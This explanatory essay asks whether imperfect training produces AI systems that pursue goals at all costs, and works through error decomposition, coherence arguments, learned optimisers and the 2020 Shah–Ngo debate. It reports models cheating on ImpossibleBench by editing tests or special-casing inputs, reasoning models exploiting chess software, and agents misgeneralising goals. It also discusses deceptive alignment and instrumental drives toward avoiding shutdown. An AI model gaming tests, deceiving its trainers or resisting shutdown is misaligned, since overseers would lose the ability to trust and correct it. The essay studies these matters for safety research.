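# Does imperfect training produce AI systems that pursue success at all costs?

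## What training does, and the ways it falls short

Present-day AI systems acquire their behaviour through training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a program until the program scores well on some measure. Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe start from a system that pursues its goal relentlessly and treats human interference as an obstacle. Training would have to produce any such system, and training is imperfect. It tries only some of the possible settings for the program's numbers, uses limited data, and aims at a measure that only roughly matches what the designers want. Researchers disagree about whether this process would produce a relentless system, and about whether its flaws make a powerful system any safer.

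For example, a programmer might tell an AI agent (a system that can edit files and run commands as well as write text) to make a failing software test pass. A test is a short piece of code that runs the program and compares its output with an expected value. The agent can find and fix the fault in the program, change the test so that the wrong output counts as right, report that it failed, or stop with the job half done.

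A single-minded optimiser is a system that always takes whichever available action best serves one goal, with no other consideration holding it back. If its goal were to make a program pass a test, it would fix the program when that was the surest route, alter the test when that was surer, and not report failure while any route was left. Real agents depart from this in two ways that can look alike from outside. A gap in willingness means that a system could do more for its goal but chooses not to, as when an agent finds the test file, has permission to edit it, and leaves it alone. A gap in ability means that a system tries to advance its goal but errs, loses track or fails to find the way, as when an agent edits the wrong file. "Willingness" here describes what a system does with its abilities and implies nothing about feelings.

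In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took coding tasks from two standard benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and they counted every pass as cheating because no honest solution could pass. GPT-5, the strongest model in their comparison, passed 54% of the impossible tasks in one set drawn from real software projects. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also wrote code that recognised the test's exact input and returned the expected answer, or defined an object that compares as equal to anything.

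In that set-up, the agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received a failure message after each unsuccessful try. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. GPT-5 could still cheat when it had a permitted way to stop, but it mostly did not, whereas a system that pursued a pass by any means would have ignored that option.

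### The training process and the trained system

Such an agent is built around a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer multiplies its inputs by some of the parameters, adds others, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters.

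The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For *n* training examples, each with an input *x* and a correct output *y*, it is the average

loss(θ) = (1/*n*) × Σ error(*f*θ(*x*), *y*)

where θ stands for all the parameters together and *f*θ for the function they produce. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then nudges that parameter the helpful way. Large training runs repeat this on batch after batch of examples.

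Language models are first trained to imitate human writing, a stage called pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. Pretraining does not reward the model for achieving anything in the world. A model pretrained on many programmers' discussions can continue a story about a failing test in any of the four ways, since programmers have done all four.

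Reinforcement learning comes next, and it does reward results. The network now acts as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what has happened so far. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. A reward is a number that a scoring procedure assigns during the episode or at its end, such as 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. Training adjusts the parameters so that the actions in high-reward episodes become more likely.

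The word "optimiser" can refer to the training process or to the trained system. In training, gradient descent searches for parameter settings that give low loss or high reward. Whether the resulting system is also an optimiser has to be judged case by case. It may search for actions that serve some internal objective, in which case researchers call it a learned optimiser, or it may carry out habits that happened to score well.

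A stronger training process does not necessarily produce a more relentless system. If the designers give a reward of 1 for reporting a contradictory test and 0 for getting it to pass, more training with better algorithms produces an agent that more reliably stops and reports the problem. Conversely, a short, sloppy training run can leave an agent stubborn if the text it imitated was full of stubbornness.

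In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training a model on an objective produces a model that satisfies it. They find this assumption even in the standard textbook account of reinforcement learning, which describes agents whose goal is to maximise reward. They reject it because of three well-known errors, and add that the objective itself is never quite the right one.

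### Four shortfalls

The errors come from statistical learning theory. Theorists had long weighed approximation error against estimation error, and Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, brought in the effect of searching only approximately. Write *L* for the average loss over all the situations a system could meet, as opposed to the training examples. The distance between the trained network and the best conceivable one, *L*(trained) − *L*(ideal), is then the sum of three parts:

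- optimisation error: *L*(trained) − *L*(best fit to the data)
- estimation error: *L*(best fit to the data) − *L*(best in class)
- approximation error: *L*(best in class) − *L*(ideal)

"Class" means every function that a network of the given design can represent under some setting of its parameters.

Approximation error comes from the limits of a network's design. A finite network cannot represent every function, so even its best parameters may fall short of the ideal. The most likely result is a gap in ability, such as an agent that loses track of a fault running through forty files. A gap in willingness is also possible if the network cannot represent a fine judgement about when further effort is worthwhile and instead follows a crude rule, such as giving up after three tries. A network too small to represent "the program does what its users need" might still represent "the test passes"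 well, leading the agent to pursue that instead.

Estimation error comes from finite data. Maier and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs and fails on unusual backgrounds, because the insects in those photographs appeared with foliage. An agent can learn the wrong goal in the same way. If every test in the training tasks was correct, then "make the program correct" and "make the test pass" earned identical rewards. An agent that learned the second goal looks faultless until it meets an incorrect test, and then it uses all its skill to make the program pass that test instead of making the program correct.

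Maier and colleagues consider limited data a more important error than limited size or limited search, because it in effect replaces the objective with a different one, while the other two leave the objective unchanged. Sometimes, though, scarce data only leaves gaps in what the agent has learned. The agent may never have seen the programming language it has to use, or it may stop after an hour, when it has nearly found the fault, because all its training tasks ended within that time.

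Optimisation error means that the search stops short of the best setting. Picture a network with a single parameter that can take whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a score at each value. (Raising a score is the same problem as lowering a loss, with the sign flipped.)

| Parameter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 11 |

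A hill-climbing search compares the scores of the neighbouring parameter values, moves to the higher one, and stops when neither is an improvement. Starting from a parameter value of 0, it climbs through scores of 2 and 4 to 7 and stops, because the neighbours score 4 and 5. The best score is 15, at parameter value 9, so the search falls short by 8. Starting from 6, it is on the right slope, but if it is limited to two steps it reaches only 12 and falls short by 3. Real networks have billions of directions in which to find an upward step, so they get stuck less easily than this toy example, and running out of steps is the more realistic problem.

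In the software case, the behaviour that earns the most reward might be a clever way of altering the test. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that the system tries, so if it never tampers with the test during training, tampering can't be reinforced. The agent may then have every skill that tampering needs and still never do it. This gap in willingness is one source of slack, the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. But a search that stops early can also leave a skill half-formed, or settle on a wrong aim that already earns most of the reward.

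A network that fits its training data less than perfectly sometimes does better on new cases, and engineers often stop training early for that reason. Optimisation error as Maier and colleagues define it can therefore be negative, although they state that none of the three errors can be. Jiao and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring optimisation error on the training data alone, where no function in the class can beat the best fit. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains how reducing one error can make another harder to control. A larger class of functions lowers approximation error but can raise estimation error, and more data lowers estimation error but means that an equally good search takes more computation.

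How big are these errors in a language model? Pure theory gives little help: the guarantees that Jiao and colleagues present for all three errors at once rely on a specially structured network. Measurement does better. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

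for *N* parameters and *D* training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no network could remove. The middle term is approximation error. The last term lumps estimation and optimisation error together, since the network sees a finite sample and takes a finite number of steps, typically in a single pass through the data. For Chinchilla, with its 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula puts the middle term at about 0.08 and the last at about 0.16. Ten times the data would roughly halve the last term, and no finite amount would bring it to zero.

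Earlier models fell further short. GPT-3 had one or two training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes most large models of that time as severely undertrained. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further a model's compute is from that of the models used to fit it. The formula also covers only text prediction, so it cannot show how close a model comes to the maximum reward in reinforcement learning, which bears more directly on relentlessness.

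The remaining shortfall is a misstated objective, which would do harm even without the other errors. Training needs an explicit formula, so designers have to translate what they want into one. Maier and colleagues cite the agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly collecting checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race. They also cite reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, that were told to beat a chess engine and often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win when legal play looked hopeless. Developers often replace the hand-written formula with a second network that learns to predict human ratings, but that network has its own approximation, estimation and optimisation errors.

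When a training objective is misstated, the typical result is a system that vigorously pursues the wrong goal, and better search makes this worse. If reward depends only on a test passing, then altering the test is a correct answer to the problem as posed. But a misstated objective can also lead a system to do too little. A penalty on long outputs may teach an agent to stop early, and a reward that ignores explanations may leave it unable to explain why it failed.

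### Telling unwilling from unable

When an agent stops early, its behaviour alone does not settle which gap is responsible. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, devised a way to separate them. They tested each model on the small pieces of a task, calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared that with what it did. With "return" for the total reward in an episode, their measure is

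goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-ability return − random return)

A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, even if they are weak, and 0 means it does no better than chance. As a hypothetical example, if random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm and the model could build one of 18 cm, it scores two thirds for building one of 17 cm.

The tasks involved building towers from three to five blocks. In some, the models did not know the blocks' heights but could take as many noisy measurements as they liked. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities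 allowed.

The scores are poor evidence about today's agents because the models date from early 2025 and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's responses. They also acknowledge a problem with their interpretation. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, in which case the apparent lack of effort with the blocks comes from following another trained objective.

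Errors can also start in a system's picture of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that had to find its way across a grid. The researchers decoded the network's internal activity and found a coarse map of the grid, which the agent's moves broadly fitted. An observer who saw only the moves of such an agent could think it was weakly committed to its goal when the problem was an inaccurate map.

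Some people think imperfect training protects us, because a process so far from perfect search will not produce a system that pursues any goal at all costs. Others, including Maier and colleagues, think the imperfection only makes the danger harder to predict, because nobody can say in advance what aim a flawed process has left in the system or at what point further optimisation becomes harmful.

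## From ideal maximisers to learned goals, 2008 to 2022

The expectation that capable AI would be relentless predates today's training methods. In 2008 there were no general-purpose AI systems to examine, so theorists reasoned about what any intelligent system would have to be like. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems would share certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. In his account, a system with goals would protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and try to understand and improve its own workings.

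Researchers now call most of these instrumental goals, meaning goals that a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. An agent told to make a software test pass cannot finish if someone switches it off halfway, and more computing time would let it try more repairs. So even a harmless goal gives a system reasons to avoid shutdown and gather computing power, although no programmer asked for either. Whether it acts on those reasons depends on its other goals. Omohundro's account leaves little room for restraint, because he expected self-improving systems to turn their goals into a utility function and act more and more like the rational agents of economic theory.

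### The money pump

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a coding agent assigns 10 to a repaired program, 4 to an honest report of failure and 0 to a broken program. It can report failure now or attempt a rewrite with an even chance of repairing or breaking the program. The rewrite has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is higher than the 4 for reporting failure, so an expected utility maximiser attempts it. It would do so at any chance of success above 40%.

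The usual reason given for expecting an AI system to behave like that was a set of coherence arguments, which aim to show that a system that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes lose things it values and get nothing in return. The best known is the money pump, which Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces to the philosopher Donald Davidson and his co-authors. In one example, a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A and $100.

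| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $99 |
| 2 | C | B | $98 |
| 3 | B | A | $97 |

The system is back where it began, but three dollars poorer and willing to repeat the trades. After 99 trades it holds A and has one dollar left. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) charges only for the last trade in the circle, which is enough to leave the system poorer. A system that foresaw the whole series might refuse the first trade, so philosophers have spent much effort on versions that also work against agents who look ahead.

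Avoiding cycles is still a long way from maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a system's preferences fit that description if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them.
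- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) is better than the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

Economists often read the axioms as rules for rational choice. Writers on AI risk used them to predict that a sufficiently advanced system would not leave itself open to foreseeable losses, and so would satisfy the axioms and maximise something.

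### What coherence leaves open

That prediction has much less content than it appears to have. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, provided the function can depend on the history, the full record of what the system has observed and done. Take any policy and define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

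The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less. (If some actions end the episode, the definition needs a small repair, because a system could give up one point by dodging an ending and then collect many more. Setting all utility to 0 after the first departure from the policy closes that loophole.)

Shah's examples include a robot that does nothing but twitch, and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both count as expected utility maximisers, and there is no obvious way to exploit either. Likewise, if the coding agent files an honest report after one failed attempt, it maximises the function that gives 1 to doing so, and if it rewrites the test, it maximises a different function. An observer who knows only that the agent is coherent therefore can't predict which of these it will do, or whether it will resist being switched off.

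Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot. But that is a fact about people and how they build machines, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice. He also noted that Omohundro's argument starts from systems that already have goals and try to achieve them by acting in the world.

One way to block Shah's construction is to allow only utility functions over states, meaning snapshots of the world at a particular time. How a system reached a state would then matter only through traces left in the snapshot. This restriction brings back something like the relentless maximiser, but only by assuming it. Shah saw no reason to suppose that an AI system's preferences would take this form. People also care about how a result is reached, for example when they tell a system to ask before it deletes anything.

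Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted that Shah's argument was technically sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. One candidate for that connection is the length of the description. The function that rationalises the twitching robot lists everything the robot does, so it predicts nothing new, whereas "wants the test to pass" is short and predicts what an agent will try next when its first repair fails. Shah himself expected a system containing an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

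Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence arguments imply a push towards goal-directedness, a weaker conclusion than the original claim that they prove it. This seems right for systems that already care about outcomes to some degree. A system that wants a repaired program but habitually undoes its own edits has a reason to drop the habit. A system that loses nothing it values by behaving as it does has no such reason to change.

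A stronger reply to Shah is that training weakens habits that achieve nothing. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so an agent that keeps undoing and redoing the same edit runs out of turns and earns less reward than one that makes progress. A utility function that places overwhelming value on going round in circles is possible in theory, but it would not last long in an environment that rewards results. Developers do train agents on long tasks where only the end result earns reward.

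This is a good reply, but accepting it means accepting Shah's main point, because the prediction now depends on a fact about training. The reply is also not enough to predict relentlessness, because an agent that wastes no effort can still have things it will not do. Training removes behaviour that lowers reward, but leaving the test file alone does not lower reward if the scoring procedure rejects edited tests. Training also cannot reinforce an edit that the agent never tries.

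### Thornley's challenge

Shah accepted the theorems and questioned what followed from them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that none of the theorems people cite shows that a system either maximises expected utility or is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the system cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bookmaker could profit from someone with inconsistent probabilities, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

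Completeness is the weak point. Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. Someone who was indifferent would then prefer the egg, so Thornley calls this different attitude a preferential gap. A system with such gaps cannot be an expected utility maximiser, because it cannot place all its options on one scale.

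A money pump can exploit gaps. Suppose A− is a slightly worse version of A, such as the egg with a dollar taken away, and the system has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. The system starts with A and accepts a swap for B, because it has no objection to B. It then accepts a swap of B for A− for the same reason, and ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

However, the system's preferences do not require it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy under which the system never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having turned down A, it refuses A− and keeps B, which violates none of its preferences because it never preferred A− to B. Thornley shows that this policy works for any system that has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Such a system never enters a position where every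 available option is worse than one it gave up.

Gaps matter for relentlessness because slightly improving one option does not make the agent prefer it. Suppose an agent writing a program has a gap between finishing the program and being switched off before it is done. Making the finished program slightly better would not make the agent prefer finishing, and the agent would have no reason to spend effort on keeping itself switched on. Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences in this way to build agents that people can shut down.

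Shah replied under Thornley's post with a small theorem. Let *A*(*x*, *y*) be the money a system would pay to move from world *x* to world *y*, and suppose that no circular series of moves ever yields a positive total. If *A*(1, 2) and *A*(2, 3) are both positive, then *A*(3, 1) must be negative, since otherwise the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 would be a money pump. Shah thought it odd to deny that this is a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that it rules out cycles but does not imply that the system maximises expected utility. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics and, more importantly, that an argument for AI risk needs separate grounds for thinking that a system will have goals, though Shah thought there were plausible ones.

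The more ambitious answer came from Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*. They treat a system with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Their committee has two members choosing a pizza:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David, the two members of a committee, both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They can both do better by agreeing that each will sometimes allow the swap he would otherwise veto, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. If this contract moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, each member gains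 0.1 in expected utility. The contract also completes the committee's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to commit to acting as utility maximisers or to rewrite themselves as utility maximisers.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. The members have to agree about which trades are likely. They also have to be far-sighted when they sign the contract and short-sighted when they trade, which is odd in a single mind. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that it makes more sense if something else, perhaps gradient descent, does the far-sighted part beforehand. The conclusion would then depend on how thoroughly training searches and what it rewards.

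The sketch also assumes that a system with gaps in its preferences judges each trade separately and rejects it if any member objects. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) sets out a rule under which the system compares whole plans, and derives conditions under which it keeps its gaps but never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker who defends coherence concedes that being impossible to exploit is not enough to give a system a utility function, and adds that the system must also never forgo a sure gain. He expects very capable AI to meet that condition. If Petersen is right, a system could meet it and still have incomplete preferences.

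Gustafsson thinks money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence. But he argues that rational agents ought to satisfy these axioms, which doesn't show that training will produce agents that do. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. According to Harris's summary of *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales denies that AI must avoid exploitation, that avoiding it requires maximising expected utility, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility is enough to predict its behaviour.

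I would not call any of this reassuring by itself.

 

The theorems do not prove that capable AI will be relentless, but they also give no reason to expect restraint. A system's goals, and how hard it pursues them, depend on how it was developed.

### Systems that search for themselves

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues took up that question for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They were concerned that gradient descent might find a learned optimiser, a system that itself searches for actions or plans that serve an internal objective. A bottle cap does not count, because it keeps water in without searching, and neither does a network that has memorised a good response to every situation it meets.

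One reason it might is variety. Suppose a training process has a fixed amount of optimisation *P* to spend on *N* kinds of task. It can tune a separate response for each kind, or it can spend an amount *x* on a general search procedure that helps with every kind by *f*(*x*). Each kind of task then benefits by

(*P* − *x*) / *N* + *f*(*x*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 100 and *f*(*x*) is the square root of *x*. With 4 kinds of task, the best plan devotes 4 of the 100 to search. With 10 kinds it devotes 25, and with 20 kinds it devotes all 100. As the tasks become more varied, preparing for each kind separately becomes less useful. A preference for compact solutions also favours search, since a search procedure can be much shorter than a list of all its outputs. Limits on running time disfavour it, because search is slow. Gradient descent must also be able to reach such a procedure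 through small improvements, which is not guaranteed.

A learned optimiser's objective can differ from the training objective because both can earn the same reward, which is also why an agent trained only on correct tests may learn the wrong goal. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* develops a related point. Gradient descent may produce whichever objective is simpler or easier to compute from the system's inputs. Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a system understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its objective.

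None of this requires thorough training. A system may learn to search well from data that is too limited to correct a wrong objective. But a learned optimiser need not be single-minded. Its objective might include limits, such as "repair the program within ten steps, without touching the tests", and its search might stop at the first plan that looks good enough.

Evolution is the standard illustration. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and it eventually produced human beings, who plan ahead and use contraception. The analogy does establish that an optimisation process can produce an optimiser with different aims, even after running for a very long time.

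The analogy with evolution gives little idea of how often gradient descent would produce unintended aims. Evolution could shape a brain only indirectly, through a genome that holds far less information than the brain later learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts each of a network's parameters directly. Developers can also inspect a system, change its training data and start again. People are a poor model for a single-minded optimiser, because they want food, company, status and sleep, these wants conflict, and few people pursue any one of them at all costs. If the analogy is evidence that training will produce unintended aims, it is also some evidence that there will be many of them.

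### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed that trained agents can learn an unintended goal. Goal misgeneralisation means that a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. The paper's main example used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits. The agent earned its reward by touching a coin, which lay at the far right-hand end of all 100,000 computer-generated training levels.

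The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped the pits and avoided the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues counted these runs, in which the agent used intact abilities for something other than getting the coin, separately from runs in which its abilities failed and it died or got stuck.

They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. The agents ran past the coin less often as that share grew, and a few per cent was enough for a large drop. This makes sense because 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels where "go to the end" and "get the coin" lead to different rewards. The remedy requires changing few levels, but someone has to know which coincidence to break. The researchers knew because they had set it up themselves. A developer training a coding agent would have to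 notice that every test in the training tasks happened to be correct.

In another game, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was always sensible. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents went on gathering keys well beyond what they could use. Omohundro had expected systems to work out that resources were useful and seek them for that reason. These agents seem to have learned to seek a resource for its own sake, because it had always gone together with reward.

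Training can therefore give a system the wrong goal and still make it competent. Limited data did not make the CoinRun agent any less effective at pursuing its goal, which counts against any general hope that imperfect training produces systems that pursue their goals only weakly. But the experiment does not show an agent pursuing its goal at all costs. The agent had no way to tamper with the game or to stop anyone from switching it off, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it would have tried.

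The experiment does not show internal search either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that writers typically describe deceptive alignment and goal misgeneralisation as a mismatch between a learned utility function and the intended one. But the CoinRun agent may have no utility function, since a learned habit of moving right and dodging obstacles would produce the same runs.

### Looking for search inside networks

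*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) investigated this by examining the inner workings of a trained network from the same line of experiments. The network had learned to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly redirect the mouse by altering them. They describe the network as pursuing several goals depending on the context, which seems different from searching for ways to achieve a single objective.

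Other networks do look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which can choose a strong move without the program's usual search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, and interfering with the activity at the relevant squares made the network choose worse moves. Bush, Chung and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found that an agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban forms plans internally and revises them before moving. When they altered the plan, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

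So ordinary training can produce something like internal search, at least in games with clear rules and a fixed way of winning. These studies do not identify an objective that such a network would carry over into other settings. They also don't show whether a general-purpose agent would keep the same aim from run to run, which researchers later tried to measure. Language-model agents can also search by writing out several plans and comparing them in plain text, even if the network does no searching within a single step.

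## The 2020 dispute over imperfect optimisers

In 2020 two researchers who both took AI risk seriously argued over whether imperfect training is a reason to worry less. Their exchange began in the comments on an essay by James Fodor on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay criticised *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) within a century at about one in ten. Fodor gave even odds that AI able to outperform people at nearly everything would arrive in that time. He then gave one in ten odds to each of three further conditions, that it could gain dominance over humanity, that it would have a reason to, and that its dominance would last, which made the overall chance one in 2,000.

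Fodor doubted that AI would have a reason to take over, partly because Ord's argument assumes a system that maximises a reward. People often settle for a good enough outcome, or follow habits and rules of thumb, and Fodor saw no reason to assume that an AI would be different.

Rohin Shah, who had questioned the coherence arguments two years earlier, disagreed in the comments. His opponent, whom another commenter calls Richard, was apparently Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher. Aird (2020) listed the resulting thread in *Collection of discussions of key cruxes related to AI safety/alignment* as worth including in its own right.

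### From "perfect" to "better than human"

Shah took his main argument from *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Designers have built nearly every AI system so far to optimise a specification fixed in advance. A superintelligent agent pursuing such a specification would have the instrumental goals that Omohundro described, such as avoiding shutdown. So people who want superintelligence without those goals will have to build AI differently. Shah attached no probability to this argument, because people may well change how they build AI. He estimated the overall risk at about 8%, and that estimate included only a 10% chance that a large share of AI systems would be motivated to seize power.

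Ngo objected that in machine learning the designers give the specification to the training process, not the AI, and that what the trained system pursues depends in complicated ways on its architecture and training. Shah conceded that trained systems may be far from optimal at their tasks. But he thought that a perfect optimiser, trained in the real world on a fixed specification, would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. He therefore thought that imperfection was too weak a reason to expect safety, especially since more computing power would make optimisers better.

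Ngo agreed that perfect optimisers would be pathological, but he denied that we can infer much from this about the systems people will train. He compared Shah's argument to a warning against building bigger bombs because a big enough bomb would collapse into a black hole and destroy the Earth. That may be true, but bombs are dangerous because of the blast, and studying black holes would not help anyone survive it. For Ngo, the AI equivalent of the blast was a system that learns a wrong goal during ordinary, imperfect training, so he was not arguing that imperfection makes AI safe.

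Shah answered that if he knew some size of bomb would destroy the Earth, but not which size, he would count that as a good reason to stop building bigger ones. This is partly fair, since we can calculate from physics how far real bombs are from becoming black holes, and nobody has a similar calculation for AI. But an unknown threshold matters only if continuing would bring us closer to it, and Ngo doubted that better optimisation alone would.

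Shah then dropped the word "perfect" and said he would make the same claims about optimisation that was significantly better than human. Ngo replied that gradient descent already qualifies, since no person can write down the parameters of a neural network that does a task well. Yet a far better version of gradient descent, run on CIFAR (a standard collection of small labelled photographs), would not produce a malicious superintelligence. The network would memorise the photographs long before that, because nothing in the training pushes it towards general intelligence. If tampering with its own loss took a few dozen correct steps, gradient descent would never find them, because a network trained only on CIFAR has no concept of tampering.

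Ngo was right about CIFAR, but he conceded more than he needed to when he granted that under perfect optimisation even an image classifier could hack its loss function. That depends on what is being optimised. If the loss is an average error over a fixed set of photographs, a network that has memorised every label already has the lowest possible loss, and seizing the computer would gain it nothing. Tampering helps only if the target is the number stored in the computer's memory. Even a perfect optimiser is therefore dangerous only if acting on the world can improve its score.

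Shah explained that by "optimisation" he had meant something more like intelligence. For his purposes, it could come from better gradient descent, a hand-written planning algorithm or a learned optimiser, as long as the result was far more capable than humans at pursuing goals. This shifted the claim from the training process, which "perfect optimiser" had described, to the trained system.

The new claim is harder to dismiss, because a system can be far from perfect and still outplan people. Chess programs make mistakes but still beat every human player. However, the new claim also assumes that training will produce a system that pursues goals at all, which Shah's argument needed to establish. And if training is imperfect, the system may pursue a different goal from the one specified, which was the danger that worried Ngo.

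The CIFAR example is now dated. Ngo said that trouble would require plenty of information about the world, and maybe interaction with it and a curriculum of tasks. Language models now get that information from pretraining, and reinforcement learning gives agents practice at acting. Models also learn about tampering from their training text, and the coding agents that rewrote contradictory tests needed only a short edit to do it. Ngo identified the conditions that matter, but his argument gives little reassurance about systems that meet them.

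Ngo also thought the argument from perfect optimisers resembled the old claims about utility maximisation, which he considered true in theory but empty in practice. Shah replied that those claims were not even true in theory. His own case began with humans building these systems, which he thought was some reason to expect them to be goal-directed.

Ngo also worried that mainstream researchers could easily answer Shah by saying that a system that does the wrong thing should be trained better. He thought this answer might fail because developers will not know how their labels affect the goals a system learns, so they will have no easy way to spend more and get more safety. This objection applies equally to strong and weak training.

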